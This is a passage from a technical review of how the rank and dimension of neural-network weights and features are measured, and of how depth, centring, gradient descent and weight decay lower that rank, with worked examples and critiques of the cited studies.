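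The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio is the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of centred feature vectors. In the same example, this is about 1,000 for two different inputs, but about 1,000,000 when i = j. Only one pair in 1,000 is of the second kind, yet these pairs double the average from 1,000 to 2,000. Leaving them out restores the right answer:

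1,000,000/2,000 = 500, but 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000.

Chun and colleagues' estimator applies this idea to every term. Subtracting an estimated mean introduces products of up to four inputs, so the estimator averages only over sets of distinct inputs. Expanding these restricted averages into ordinary sums keeps the amount of computation growing at the same rate as for the uncorrected estimate. A small bias remains because the final estimate is a ratio of two unbiased estimates, and such a ratio is not itself unbiased.

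A test of the estimator on Llama 3, an open-weight language model, used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the 4,096 features of each sentence's last token. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low, although it still showed roughly how dimension rises and falls across layers. Correcting for the sampling of inputs removed most of the dependence on sample size, while correcting only for the sampling of units hardly helped.

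Correcting for units can even be wrong for an artificial network. If the 1,000 independent features were a sample from an infinite supply of such features, the true dimension would be infinite, and the fully corrected estimator would estimate that infinite value. The estimator that corrects only for inputs estimates the dimension of the 1,000 features the network has.

Noise in the features has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimension of a table of transformer states, in which each row is one token's average state over many contexts. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some noise in every direction, which flattens the spectrum and makes the measured dimension too high. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so the bias could have distorted the comparison between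 them. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves, computes a table from each half, and uses the cross-covariance between the two tables. Noise that is independent between the halves then cancels on average.

Effective rank is harder to correct. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, finds that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K for K samples, but the size of the bias also depends on the whole spectrum. For r equal variances, the shortfall is about r²/(2K). This formula gives 50 at 10,000 samples, which matches the table, but 500 at 1,000 samples, where the actual shortfall is about 393. Shrinkage, which moves the sample covariance towards a simpler matrix, can reduce the spread of the eigenvalues, but the effective rank then depends on the choice of that matrix. If repeating the measurement on half of the inputs changes the value substantially, the value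 still depends on the sample size.

### Centring

Subtracting each feature's mean can matter more than the choice of measure. For example, if 100 uncorrelated features each have variance 1 and their mean vector has length 10, a typical feature has a mean as large as its standard deviation. Without centring, the mean adds 10² = 100 to the eigenvalue along its direction, so one eigenvalue is 101 and the other 99 are 1.

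| Measure | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.98 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 3.88 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from σᵢ² | 19 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from σᵢ | 88 | 100 |

Features after a ReLU are never negative, so they have a positive mean unless they are always zero. For independent ReLU units with standard normal inputs, the uncentred stable rank approaches π as the number of units grows. A low uncentred stable rank in such a layer may therefore be unrelated to how the network distinguishes inputs, because the mean is the same for every input and the next layer's bias can cancel it.

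Activations can also be centred in two ways. Subtracting each unit's mean over inputs leaves the variation between inputs, which is usually the quantity of interest. Subtracting each input's mean over units leaves the variation between units within each input. Chun and colleagues show that the two methods generally give different dimensions.

### Normalisation and outlier features

Dividing each row of the feature matrix by its length, as Huh and colleagues do when they use cosines, stops inputs with large features from dominating the result. If four inputs have features along four different axes, with lengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the uncentred feature matrix is the running example, with a stable rank of 1.375. Row normalisation turns it into the identity, which has a stable rank of 4. But row normalisation does not replace centring. In the example with a mean of length 10, nearly all the rows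 have similar lengths, so normalising them leaves the stable rank close to 2.

An outlier feature can keep the stable rank near 1, but it has much less effect on the effective rank computed from unsquared singular values. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated features, of which 999 have standard deviation 1 and one has standard deviation 30. The stable rank is 1 + 999/900 = 2.11, and the effective rank is about 76 using squared singular values and 932 using unsquared ones. Without the outlier, all three would be 999. Centring removes an outlier that takes almost the same large value for every input, but it would not remove this one, which varies between inputs.

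Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts the features on the same scale but discards any information in their original scales. Invertible linear maps such as this one can change effective rank, as the running example showed, although Gupta states that they leave it unchanged. Reporting the measure with and without the outliers shows how much it depends on them.

### Which layer and which inputs

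Many image networks trained without labels have a small extra network, the projector, that developers discard after training. Garrido and colleagues originally computed RankMe on the projector's output. Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the main network's output instead, because public releases usually omit the projector. Values from the two outputs are not interchangeable. Gowda and Mittal report both the lowest value across all layers and the value in the penultimate layer. The lowest value indicates a bottleneck, but the layer where it occurs can change during training.

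Gowda and Mittal measure features on training inputs without data augmentation, while Huh and colleagues use test inputs. Training inputs show how the network represents the examples it fitted, which it may have collapsed onto a few directions. Test inputs show whether any such collapse extends to new data. No measure can exceed the number of inputs, and Gowda and Mittal's synthetic experiments used only 32 training inputs. With 32 inputs, even 256 independent units of equal variance would have a stable rank of only about 17.

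### What a paper must state

To make a reported value reproducible, a paper must state:

- **The matrix:** weights, the change in weights since initialisation, features, covariance or Gram matrix, and how any convolution kernels, image positions or tokens became rows and columns.
- **The formula:** whether the singular values are squared, and whether the entropy is exponentiated or divided by its maximum.
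- **The place and time:** the layer, whether the measurement comes before or after the nonlinearity and any normalisation layer, and the training step.
- **The inputs:** the dataset, whether they are training or held-out inputs, their number and mix of classes, and any augmentation.
- **The preparation:** centring, row normalisation, rescaling of features and treatment of outliers, in the order applied.
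- **The computation:** numerical precision, any bias correction, and, for approximate methods, the numbers of iterations and random vectors.
- **The uncertainty:** the spread over random samples of inputs and over training runs, and the value on half of the inputs.

A complete description can be short, as in this example: "We computed the stable rank of the 2,048 penultimate features after ReLU at the final training step, using 50,000 unaugmented validation images drawn equally from all classes. We subtracted the column means, did no other rescaling, and used an exact decomposition in double precision. We report the mean and range over five training runs, and the appendix gives values for 25,000 images."

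## Depth and low-rank features

Linear networks allow depth to be studied by itself because extra layers do not enlarge the set of functions they can compute. The product of sixteen 32 × 32 matrices is another 32 × 32 matrix. If deep linear networks still have lower-rank features than shallow ones, the cause must be how the layers produce that matrix. Huh and colleagues ran many of their experiments on linear networks and repeated several with nonlinear ones. They measured rank as the spectral entropy of a Gram matrix of uncentred cosines.

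### Random networks

To measure the effect of depth before training, Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, all 32 units wide. They passed 256 random inputs through each network and computed the spectral entropy of the Gram matrix. The distribution of entropies shifted towards lower values as depth increased. This happened in both linear and ReLU networks, whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

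Huh and colleagues also state a theorem for linear networks. If d square weight matrices have independent entries from the same normal distribution, then in the limit of infinite width n, the spectral entropy of the product W_d…W₁, measured relative to its maximum log n, falls as d increases. In the proof, they write the entropy as an integral over the known limiting distribution of the singular values. They then assert that the derivative with respect to depth is negative, calling the calculation "messy but straightforward".

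If the entropy uses squared singular values, a short calculation supplies the missing step. Rescale the squared singular values x so that their mean is 1. In the limit, the mean of xᵏ is

m(k) = Γ((d + 1)k + 1) / (Γ(k + 1) Γ(dk + 2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The derivative of m(k) at k = 1 is the mean of x log x, which is exactly the gap between log n and the entropy. It works out to

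log n − H = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d + 1).

The d-th layer therefore lowers the entropy by 1/(d + 1). The same moments give a participation ratio of n/(d + 1). The table shows each measure as a percentage of the width.

| Depth | Effective rank, from σᵢ | Effective rank, from σᵢ² | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 43% | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% | 20% | 8.2% |
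| 8 | 33% | 16% | 11% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 19% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

These percentages hold when the width is much larger than the depth. At a fixed width, the product approaches a rank-one matrix as depth increases, because the gap between its two largest singular values grows exponentially. Huh and colleagues found that the spectra of products of 32 × 32 matrices already resemble the theoretical ones. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks or trained weights.

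### Trained networks

In their main training experiments, Huh and colleagues used least squares to train networks to reproduce the outputs of a target matrix of known rank, the task rank, from fewer examples than the networks had weights. Training moved the spectral entropy towards that of the target, but deeper networks stopped at lower values, even when all the networks had zero training error. In one such comparison, networks with four or eight layers predicted held-out data better than shallower or deeper ones. The entropy also fell with depth for six nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU and tanh.

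To test whether gradient descent caused the bias, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of one to eight layers with six optimisers. Four use gradients (stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam and L-BFGS). The other two are CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and random search, which keeps the best of 100,000 random networks. Entropy fell with depth under all six. However, random search never reached zero training error, so its result adds little to the measurements on random networks. Only CMA-ES therefore provides evidence that the bias survives without gradients in networks that fit the data.

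Deep networks also start training with a lower rank than shallow ones, but this does not fully explain why they finish with a lower rank. Huh and colleagues started linear networks of every depth from the same distribution as a 32-layer network and trained them on a target of rank 24. The shallow networks still ended with higher entropy than the deep ones.

But the deepest networks in this experiment did not fit the training data. In a related test on a deep linear network, the training loss stayed at 0.08 from epoch 3,000 to 10,000, even with the best of five learning rates. A linear network of any depth can represent the target exactly, so training had failed. A network that has learned only 15 of the target's 24 directions has a low rank for that reason alone. Huh and colleagues argue that the low-rank bias causes the poor fit. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the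 general difficulty of training very deep plain networks.

Targets of lower rank give a cleaner comparison, because networks of every depth fitted the training data when the task rank was 16 or 4. Deeper networks had lower test error at rank 4 but higher test error at rank 30, which is close to the maximum of 32. Depth therefore acts like a prior assumption that the target is low-rank, and it makes generalization worse when that assumption is wrong.

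When training data are noisy, a network that fits them less closely can make better predictions. Huh and colleagues added fixed random errors to the training outputs of a rank-24 target. Shallow networks fitted the errors perfectly but predicted noise-free test data less well than deeper networks, which could not fit the errors perfectly.

### The volume conjecture

Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger proportion of a deeper network's weight settings give low-rank features, and that training is therefore more likely to end at such a setting. The random networks support the claim about proportions, at least for normally and uniformly distributed weights. The inference to training is less secure because it depends on the rank among settings that fit the training data. Almost none of the random networks fit any training data, so the sampling experiment did not measure that rank.

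One could test the inference by drawing random weights until they fit the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analyse this "guess and check" procedure for matrix factorisation, in which the layers are the factors of an unknown matrix. They prove that its solutions generalise better as depth increases, which fits the conjecture, but worse as width increases. They also prove that gradient descent can generalise better than guess and check. Volume therefore cannot fully explain why trained networks generalise, even in this simple setting.

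Experiments on the broader idea that well-generalising solutions fill most of the available volume have given mixed results. Pakman and colleagues recount that Peleg and Hein found guess and check worse than gradient training with at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues, using far more data, found that typical low-loss settings often generalise about as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues reconcile the two results by finding that the advantage of gradient training shrinks with more data. They also object that "generalising solutions are plentiful" comes close to restating what needs explaining, since whether a solution generalises depends on the test data. The conjecture about rank partly avoids this objection, because one can measure the rank of features without test labels.

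### Linear overparameterisation

Huh and colleagues use linear overparameterisation to deepen nonlinear networks without enlarging the set of functions the networks can express. They replace each linear layer with a product of several linear layers that have no nonlinearity between them. For a convolution, they follow the original kernel with 1 × 1 convolutions. The inner layers are wide enough for the product to equal any matrix the original layer could hold. Multiplying the factors together after training recovers a network of the original size.

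They applied this to a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers and measured the following test accuracies on two datasets of small images.

| Linear layers per original layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 reached 6.5 points and then shrank as the product grew longer. On ImageNet, two linear layers per original layer raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1% in AlexNet, from 62.8% to 63.7% in ResNet10 and from 67.3% to 67.7% in ResNet18. The gain was smaller for deeper original networks, and there was none from ResNet34 on. The CIFAR figures are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every row. But Huh and colleagues put the variation between runs below 0.3 points, far too small to explain the CIFAR-100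 result.

The overparameterised CIFAR-100 network also had a more concentrated Gram spectrum than the original. Lower rank therefore accompanied higher accuracy, but this does not show that one caused the other. Huh and colleagues partly test this by penalising various quantities directly during training.

| Change to the CIFAR-100 network | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on effective rank | 57.2% | 0.2 |
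| Penalty on the nuclear norm | 58.1% | 1.1 |
| Penalty on stable rank | 58.3% | 1.3 |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 60.0% | 3.0 |
| Two linear layers per original layer | 61.2% | 4.2 |

The gain from penalising effective rank is no larger than the variation between runs. Penalising the absolute size of individual weights, which does not target rank, worked better than all three penalties meant to lower rank. If low rank were the main source of the benefit, we would expect the rank penalties to work better.

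The comparison is inconclusive because Huh and colleagues do not report how much each penalty lowered the rank, and a penalty that barely changed it would have little effect on accuracy. They suggest that overparameterisation combines the bias of depth with a change in how gradient descent moves, which a penalty may not reproduce. This is plausible, but it would mean that low rank alone does not explain the gain.

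### How much of the low rank is a shared mean?

Part of the fall in rank in ReLU networks may come from the positive mean that uncentred ReLU features share. Linear networks with zero-mean inputs have essentially no such shared direction, so their rank falls because of matrix multiplication.

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the rule for how the angle θ between two inputs changes in a random ReLU layer of infinite width:

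cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Two inputs that start orthogonal have a cosine similarity of 1/π ≈ 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 with depth. For a ReLU unit with standard normal input, the squared mean activation is also 1/π of the mean squared activation. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses this ratio to predict how strongly a common mean builds up across layers.

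The rule lets us calculate how much centring matters. Suppose 256 inputs have equal length and are mutually orthogonal. After any number of layers, all pairs have the same cosine c, so the Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 255c and 255 eigenvalues of 1 − c. Centring removes the large eigenvalue and leaves the others equal.

| Depth | Cosine between inputs | Effective rank, uncentred | Effective rank, centred |
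|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 81 | 255 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 33 | 255 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 11 | 255 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 255 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 255 |

In this idealised case, the shared direction accounts for the entire fall in effective rank. The features still vary across inputs along 255 equally strong directions, but this variation becomes small compared with the mean.

Huh and colleagues' random ReLU networks were only 32 units wide, and their 256 inputs could not all be orthogonal in 32 dimensions. Jakub and Nica show that at finite width, random fluctuations make angles shrink exponentially with depth, faster than the infinite-width rule predicts. These fluctuations also differ between pairs of inputs, so centred features can lose rank too. The measured fall in rank in these networks therefore probably mixes both effects, in unknown proportions. Huh and colleagues tried a correlation kernel,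 but it subtracts each input's mean over units, which does not in general remove a direction shared by all inputs.

### Rank collapse and batch normalisation

Features that have almost collapsed to rank one can prevent a network from learning. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) trace this to the final layer's gradients in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*. For each unit of that layer, the gradient from a training example points along that example's feature vector, so if all the feature vectors lie on one line, every example can move the unit's weights only along that line. In their tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, plain ReLU networks of width 128 essentially failed to learn when they had more than about ten layers.

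Batch normalisation rescales each unit so that its activations have a fixed mean square over a batch, usually after subtracting their mean. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that, in a random linear network of any depth, batch normalisation keeps the participation ratio of the uncentred features at least on the order of the square root of the width. The proof requires full-rank inputs, weights distributed symmetrically around zero, skip connections that make each layer's own contribution small, and some technical assumptions. In simulations, ReLU networks and networks without skip connections also avoided rank collapse.

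The theorem covers batch normalisation without mean subtraction, so the protection does not come from centring. When every unit has a mean square of 1, the participation ratio of n units is n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between different units. With 256 units, a participation ratio of 16 corresponds to a q of only about 0.06. Symmetric random weights make positive and negative correlations equally likely, and the proof uses this balance to show that the correlations can't all be large.

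Daneshmand and colleagues also changed the rank before training. When they adjusted the starting weights of plain networks to raise the participation ratio in each layer, the networks became trainable at large depths and eventually outperformed networks with batch normalisation. They then lowered the rank of the features in batch-normalised networks by drawing the starting weights from between 0 and 2/√n instead of between −1/√n and 1/√n. This kept the variance of the weights the same, but two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, could no longer fit CIFAR-10. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, though making all the weights positive changes more about a network than its rank.

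Milder forms of low rank seem much less harmful. Gowda and Mittal followed up on Huh and colleagues' work with 4,084 training runs on linear targets of known rank. Only 0.9% of the runs stuck at rank one reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 41% of the runs that stayed at a low but less extreme rank and 35% of those that kept a high rank throughout.

The rank-one state also came more from the networks' starting condition than from learning. When Gowda and Mittal repeated the main part of their experiment with three random seeds, all 2,846 runs that ended in this state had a stable rank of at most 1.05 after a single gradient step. They had set half of the runs to start near rank one, but 29% of the runs with ordinary starting weights also ended there. The state was more common in deeper networks. It also occurred in 44% of plain nonlinear networks, compared with 8.5% of those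 with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Skip connections do less to preserve rank if each layer's contribution stays at a fixed strength as depth grows. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that linear networks with such connections still approach rank one at sufficient depth unless they include normalisation. Everett finds a similar dependence in the feedforward blocks of transformers at initialisation. Without skip connections, the effective rank of the network's input-output Jacobian collapsed over 48 blocks. With them it declined slowly, and it stayed high when each block's contribution was divided by the square root of the number of blocks.

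The drawback is that signals then mostly bypass the blocks, and the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. Results on plain stacks of layers therefore overstate how much depth lowers rank in modern architectures. Even Huh and colleagues found that the entropy of linear networks with skip connections levelled off after eight layers.

### Depth and neural collapse

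Neural collapse is a pattern that many classifiers approach when training continues long after they have fitted their training data. The features of all training inputs in a class converge to the class mean. After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths, the angles between them are equal and as large as possible, and the final layer's weights align with them. For K classes, the centred class means have K − 1 equal nonzero singular values, so their effective rank is K − 1, the maximum for K centred means. With ten classes, the effective rank is nine, which is low compared with hundreds of features.

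In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) study how depth affects this pattern in a deep unconstrained-feature model. The model treats the features entering the last L layers as free variables, as though the earlier layers could produce any features. The last layers are linear, and training minimises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, without weight decay.

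Once the model classifies every example correctly, its loss keeps falling as its logits (the scores it gives to the classes) grow. An arrangement that produces larger logits from weights of the same norm therefore has an advantage. If the feature matrix and the L weight matrices each have Frobenius norm 1 and r equal singular values, each singular value is 1/√r. When the matrices' singular directions line up, their product has singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2) and a Frobenius norm of r^(−L/2).

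With ten classes and L = 3, this norm is 9^(−1.5) ≈ 0.037 for neural collapse and 5^(−1.5) ≈ 0.089 for an arrangement that uses five directions. The lower-rank arrangement's logits are therefore 2.4 times as large at L = 3 and 19 times as large at L = 10. It separates the classes by smaller angles, but in a deep enough network the larger logits more than make up for this in the training loss.

Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is no longer the best solution with at least six classes when L = 2, or at least four classes when L ≥ 3. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. As L goes to infinity, the best solution within a restricted family has rank two, with the classes evenly spaced around a circle.

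In simulations with ten classes, the average effective rank of the logits after training fell as L increased. Individual runs still differed widely. With L = 3, one ended at 8.9, close to neural collapse, and another at 4.3.

In simulations with L = 3 and a special symmetric starting point, larger initial weights led to a higher final effective rank. While the weights are small, the larger singular values grow disproportionately fast, and larger initial weights shorten this phase. Wider networks also ended with a higher effective rank. Initialisation therefore matters more in this model than the least-squares experiments of Huh and colleagues suggested.

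Garrod and colleagues tested the prediction about depth on a ResNet-20 image classifier ending in one to eight fully connected ReLU layers. The effective rank of the average logits for each class fell as they added layers, more clearly on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. Among 45 networks trained on the digits, those with a lower effective rank tended to generalise worse, although the relationship was loose and the networks also differed in depth and width. This agrees with the least-squares results for high-rank targets, where depth raised the test error at rank 30. Separating ten classes by the largest possible equal angles takes nine directions, so a bias towards fewer directions can lower accuracy.

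## How gradient descent and weight decay lower rank

Depth concentrates a network's spectrum before training begins, and training can concentrate it further. In deep linear networks, gradient descent strengthens strong directions faster than weak ones. Weight decay then removes directions that the training data only weakly reinforce. Both effects can be derived exactly for linear networks. Results for nonlinear networks are weaker, and some show the opposite.

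### Growth rates in deep linear networks

A linear network of depth N computes a single matrix W = W_N…W₁. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) derive how the singular values of W change under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assume the layers start balanced, meaning W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers. Balanced layers all have the same singular values, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. Small random weights are approximately balanced.

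A direction with singular value σ in W then has singular value s = σ^(1/N) in every layer, so σ is the product of N equal numbers. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases.

1. A small change in one of the N numbers changes σ by s^(N−1) times as much.
2. Gradient flow therefore increases each number at the rate s^(N−1)g.
3. All N numbers change at once, so σ grows at the rate N · s^(N−1) · s^(N−1)g.

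Substituting s = σ^(1/N) gives

dσ/dt = N σ^(2−2/N) g.

At depth 1 the growth rate does not depend on σ. At depth 2 it is proportional to σ, and at great depth it is nearly proportional to σ².

Suppose two singular values start at 0.01, and g stays at 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The table shows the second value when the first reaches 1. The last column gives the limit of the second value as the first grows without bound.

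| Depth | Growth rate | Second singular value | Effective rank, from σᵢ | Limit of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | 0.505 | 1.89 | None |
| 2 | 2σg | 0.100 | 1.36 | None |
| 3 | 3σ^(4/3)g | 0.045 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4σ^(3/2)g | 0.033 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| Very large | proportional to σ²g | 0.020 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

Adding the second layer causes most of the change. The size of the initial weights also matters. At depth 2, the second singular value in this example ends at the square root of its starting value, so it would end at 0.1 if it started at 0.01, but at 0.01 if it started at 0.0001. At depth 1, it ends above 0.5 from any positive starting value.

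Treating the gradient g as constant is a simplification, because g shrinks as the network fits a direction. If the training data determine the whole target matrix, a weak direction keeps its gradient until the network learns it, so depth changes only the order in which the network learns the directions. The final rank is lower only if the strong directions can fit the data before the weak ones grow.

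Matrix completion is a problem of this kind. The network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to predict the others. Arora and colleagues hid most entries of random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and trained linear networks with two, three or four layers on the rest. Networks of every depth recovered the matrix when many entries were visible, but when few were, those with three or four layers made much smaller errors than those with two. Smaller initial weights lowered the rank further in two-layer networks but had no visible effect in three-layer ones.

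### Why norms do not explain the bias

An earlier conjecture was that gradient descent on a product of two matrices finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The low-rank bias would then be a side effect of keeping the weights small. But Arora and colleagues found that when few entries were visible, their networks reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than that solution.

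Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, make this precise with a proof about a 2 × 2 matrix. The observed entries are w₁₂ = 1, w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, and w₁₁ is missing. Every solution has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, but its effective rank depends on w₁₁.

| w₁₁ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank, from σᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
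| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

A small norm requires w₁₁ to stay near 0, while a low effective rank requires it to grow without limit, so the problem distinguishes between the two explanations. With two or more balanced layers, the growth law slows a singular value as it nears zero, so it never reaches zero and the determinant w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁ cannot change sign during training. If the determinant starts positive, w₁₁w₂₂ must stay above w₁₂w₂₁. As the network fits the visible entries, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, which forces w₁₁ towards infinity. Every norm then diverges while the effective rank falls to 1.

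The theorem covers only the half of random initialisations in which the determinant starts out positive. Razin and Cohen also prove that training pushes w₁₁ to large finite values when w₂₂ is slightly different from 0. If w₂₂ is 0.1, for example, the completion with w₁₁ = 10 has rank exactly 1. Their example rules out norms as a general explanation, but it does not show that low rank predicts well, because the visible entries do not determine whether the missing one should be 0 or a million.

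### Two-layer nonlinear networks

ReLU and similar functions break the derivation, because different inputs switch on different units. Results for nonlinear networks therefore depend heavily on the data.

*Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) covers a favourable case, in which the inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another. It studies two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, with only the first layer trained. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. In this setting, gradient flow ends with a first-layer matrix of rank at most two, however many units the layer has.

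This happens because gradient flow on this kind of classification loss approaches a solution in which each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a unit's response to an input depends almost entirely on that input's own term in the sum, and the sign of that term depends only on the input's label and the unit's output weight. All units with positive output weights therefore respond positively to the same inputs and end up with parallel weight vectors. The same is true of units with negative output weights, so the weight vectors point in at most two directions.

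For ordinary gradient descent, the corresponding theorem bounds the stable rank by a constant. Near-orthogonality is a strong requirement. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 cannot all be close to orthogonal because each has only 3,072 pixel values. In experiments on these images, a low stable rank depended on small initial weights.

Gradient flow can miss the lowest-rank solution even with only two training examples. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, consider ReLU networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The two input vectors have length one and form an angle between 90 and 180 degrees, and the two target vectors are linearly independent. A first layer of rank 1 can fit such data if the two hidden units' weight vectors point in opposite directions, so that each unit responds to only one of the examples.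 But whenever gradient flow from small initial weights reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2.

In the simplest route to this outcome, one unit initially responds only to x₁ and the other only to x₂. Each unit then receives gradients from a single input, so its weight vector grows along that input. If the initial weights are tiny, the two vectors end up nearly equal in length, with an angle of about θ between them. Their stable rank is then about 2/(1 + |cos θ|), by the formula for two columns of equal length, which gives 1.33 at 120 degrees and 1.70 at 100 degrees. A random start has this form with probability 2(θ/360°)², or 22% at 120 degrees. Timor and colleagues prove that the weights end up far from any rank-1 matrix with at least this probability, and in their simulations this happened much more often.

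This result limits how far the linear theory extends, though the rank of a 2 × 2 matrix can't fall far. In larger networks, it may be more promising to ask how many directions training changes, whatever the rank of the weights.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) analyze two-layer networks with d inputs and K outputs, where K is below d/2. They fix the second layer, start the first layer as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and assume uncorrelated input features of equal variance. Nearly all of the change in the first layer then falls within 2K directions on each side of the weight matrix, and the initial weights and first gradient determine these directions. In a linear network, the gradient has rank at most K because the error signal has only K components. A smooth activation function is almost linear for small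 inputs, so the gradient starts out close to rank K. The slope of ReLU jumps between 0 and 1 however small the weights are, so the first ReLU gradient can already spread over many more directions. In the simulations, the weights changed noticeably more in the remaining directions with ReLU and its variants than with smooth functions.

The weights themselves stay full rank because the directions that training doesn't change keep their initial size. Suppose d = 32, K = 4 and the initial singular values are all 0.1. If training raises eight of them to 1, the stable rank falls from 32 to 8.24, but the effective rank computed from unsquared singular values falls only to about 18.

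Xu and colleagues also used the predicted directions to train smaller networks. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, they replaced the inner 784 × 784 weight matrices with 20 × 20 ones and added a trainable 784 × 20 matrix at each end. The small network matched the full one almost exactly when these outer matrices were initialized to the predicted directions, but got stuck at a clearly higher loss when they were initialized randomly. When they compressed the final layers of an image network in the same way and froze the rest, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. Doubling the number of directions from 2K to 4K recovered much of that accuracy.

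The concentration was weaker but still present with Adam and Muon, two optimisers that rescale the gradient. It also depends on having few outputs. The modular-arithmetic transformers in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* needed 80 to 100 directions of change in each matrix. They had K = 97 possible answers, so even a bound of 2K would allow 194 directions.

### Weight decay and small batches

None of these derivations involves weight decay. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derive a bound on rank from weight decay and batch size, with almost no assumptions about the data or the architecture. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of B examples, with learning rate μ. Weight decay adds the penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

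1. For one example, the gradient with respect to a fully connected layer W is δfᵀ, where f is the input to the layer and δ describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. This matrix has rank 1.
2. The gradient G of a batch averages B such matrices, so its rank is at most B.
3. One step changes the weights from W to (1 − 2μλ)W − μG.
4. After n steps, the weights are (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ times their old value plus a weighted sum of n batch gradients. The sum has rank at most nB.
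5. Once the norm of W has settled, the old part is a negligible fraction ε of the total when (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ is at most ε/2, which takes about log(2/ε)/(2μλ) steps.

The weights therefore lie within a relative distance ε of some matrix whose rank is at most

B log(2/ε) / (2μλ).

The 2 inside the logarithm allows for an old matrix up to twice as large as the current one. (A 2026 summary of the argument, *The Secret Low Rank Bias of Regularized SGD* (2026), replaces log(2/ε) with log(1/ε) and loses the 2 in the denominator, which nearly doubles the bound.)

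With B = 16, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 848,000. A layer with 1,000 units cannot have a rank above 1,000, so at ordinary settings the bound does not restrict its rank. The bound is this large because the old weights take about 53,000 steps to fade, or 17 passes through CIFAR-10. Each image contributes 17 gradients in that time, and the derivation counts each gradient as a new direction. PyTorch omits the factor of 2 from its decay step, so using the same λ there would double the bound.

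To show that the bound can fall below a real network's width, Galanti and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 units per layer, B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. But a random 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with independent normal entries would also satisfy this bound, since keeping its 7,100 strongest directions leaves a relative error of about 14%, well below the 30% that ε allows.

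Convolutions weaken the argument further. A convolution applies the same weights to many patches of an image, and each patch adds a rank-one term to the gradient, so the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. A 3 × 3 kernel sliding over a 32 × 32 image covers 1,024 patches, so a single image can produce a full-rank update in a layer with 64 output channels. The same problem arises in transformers, where every token contributes a term.

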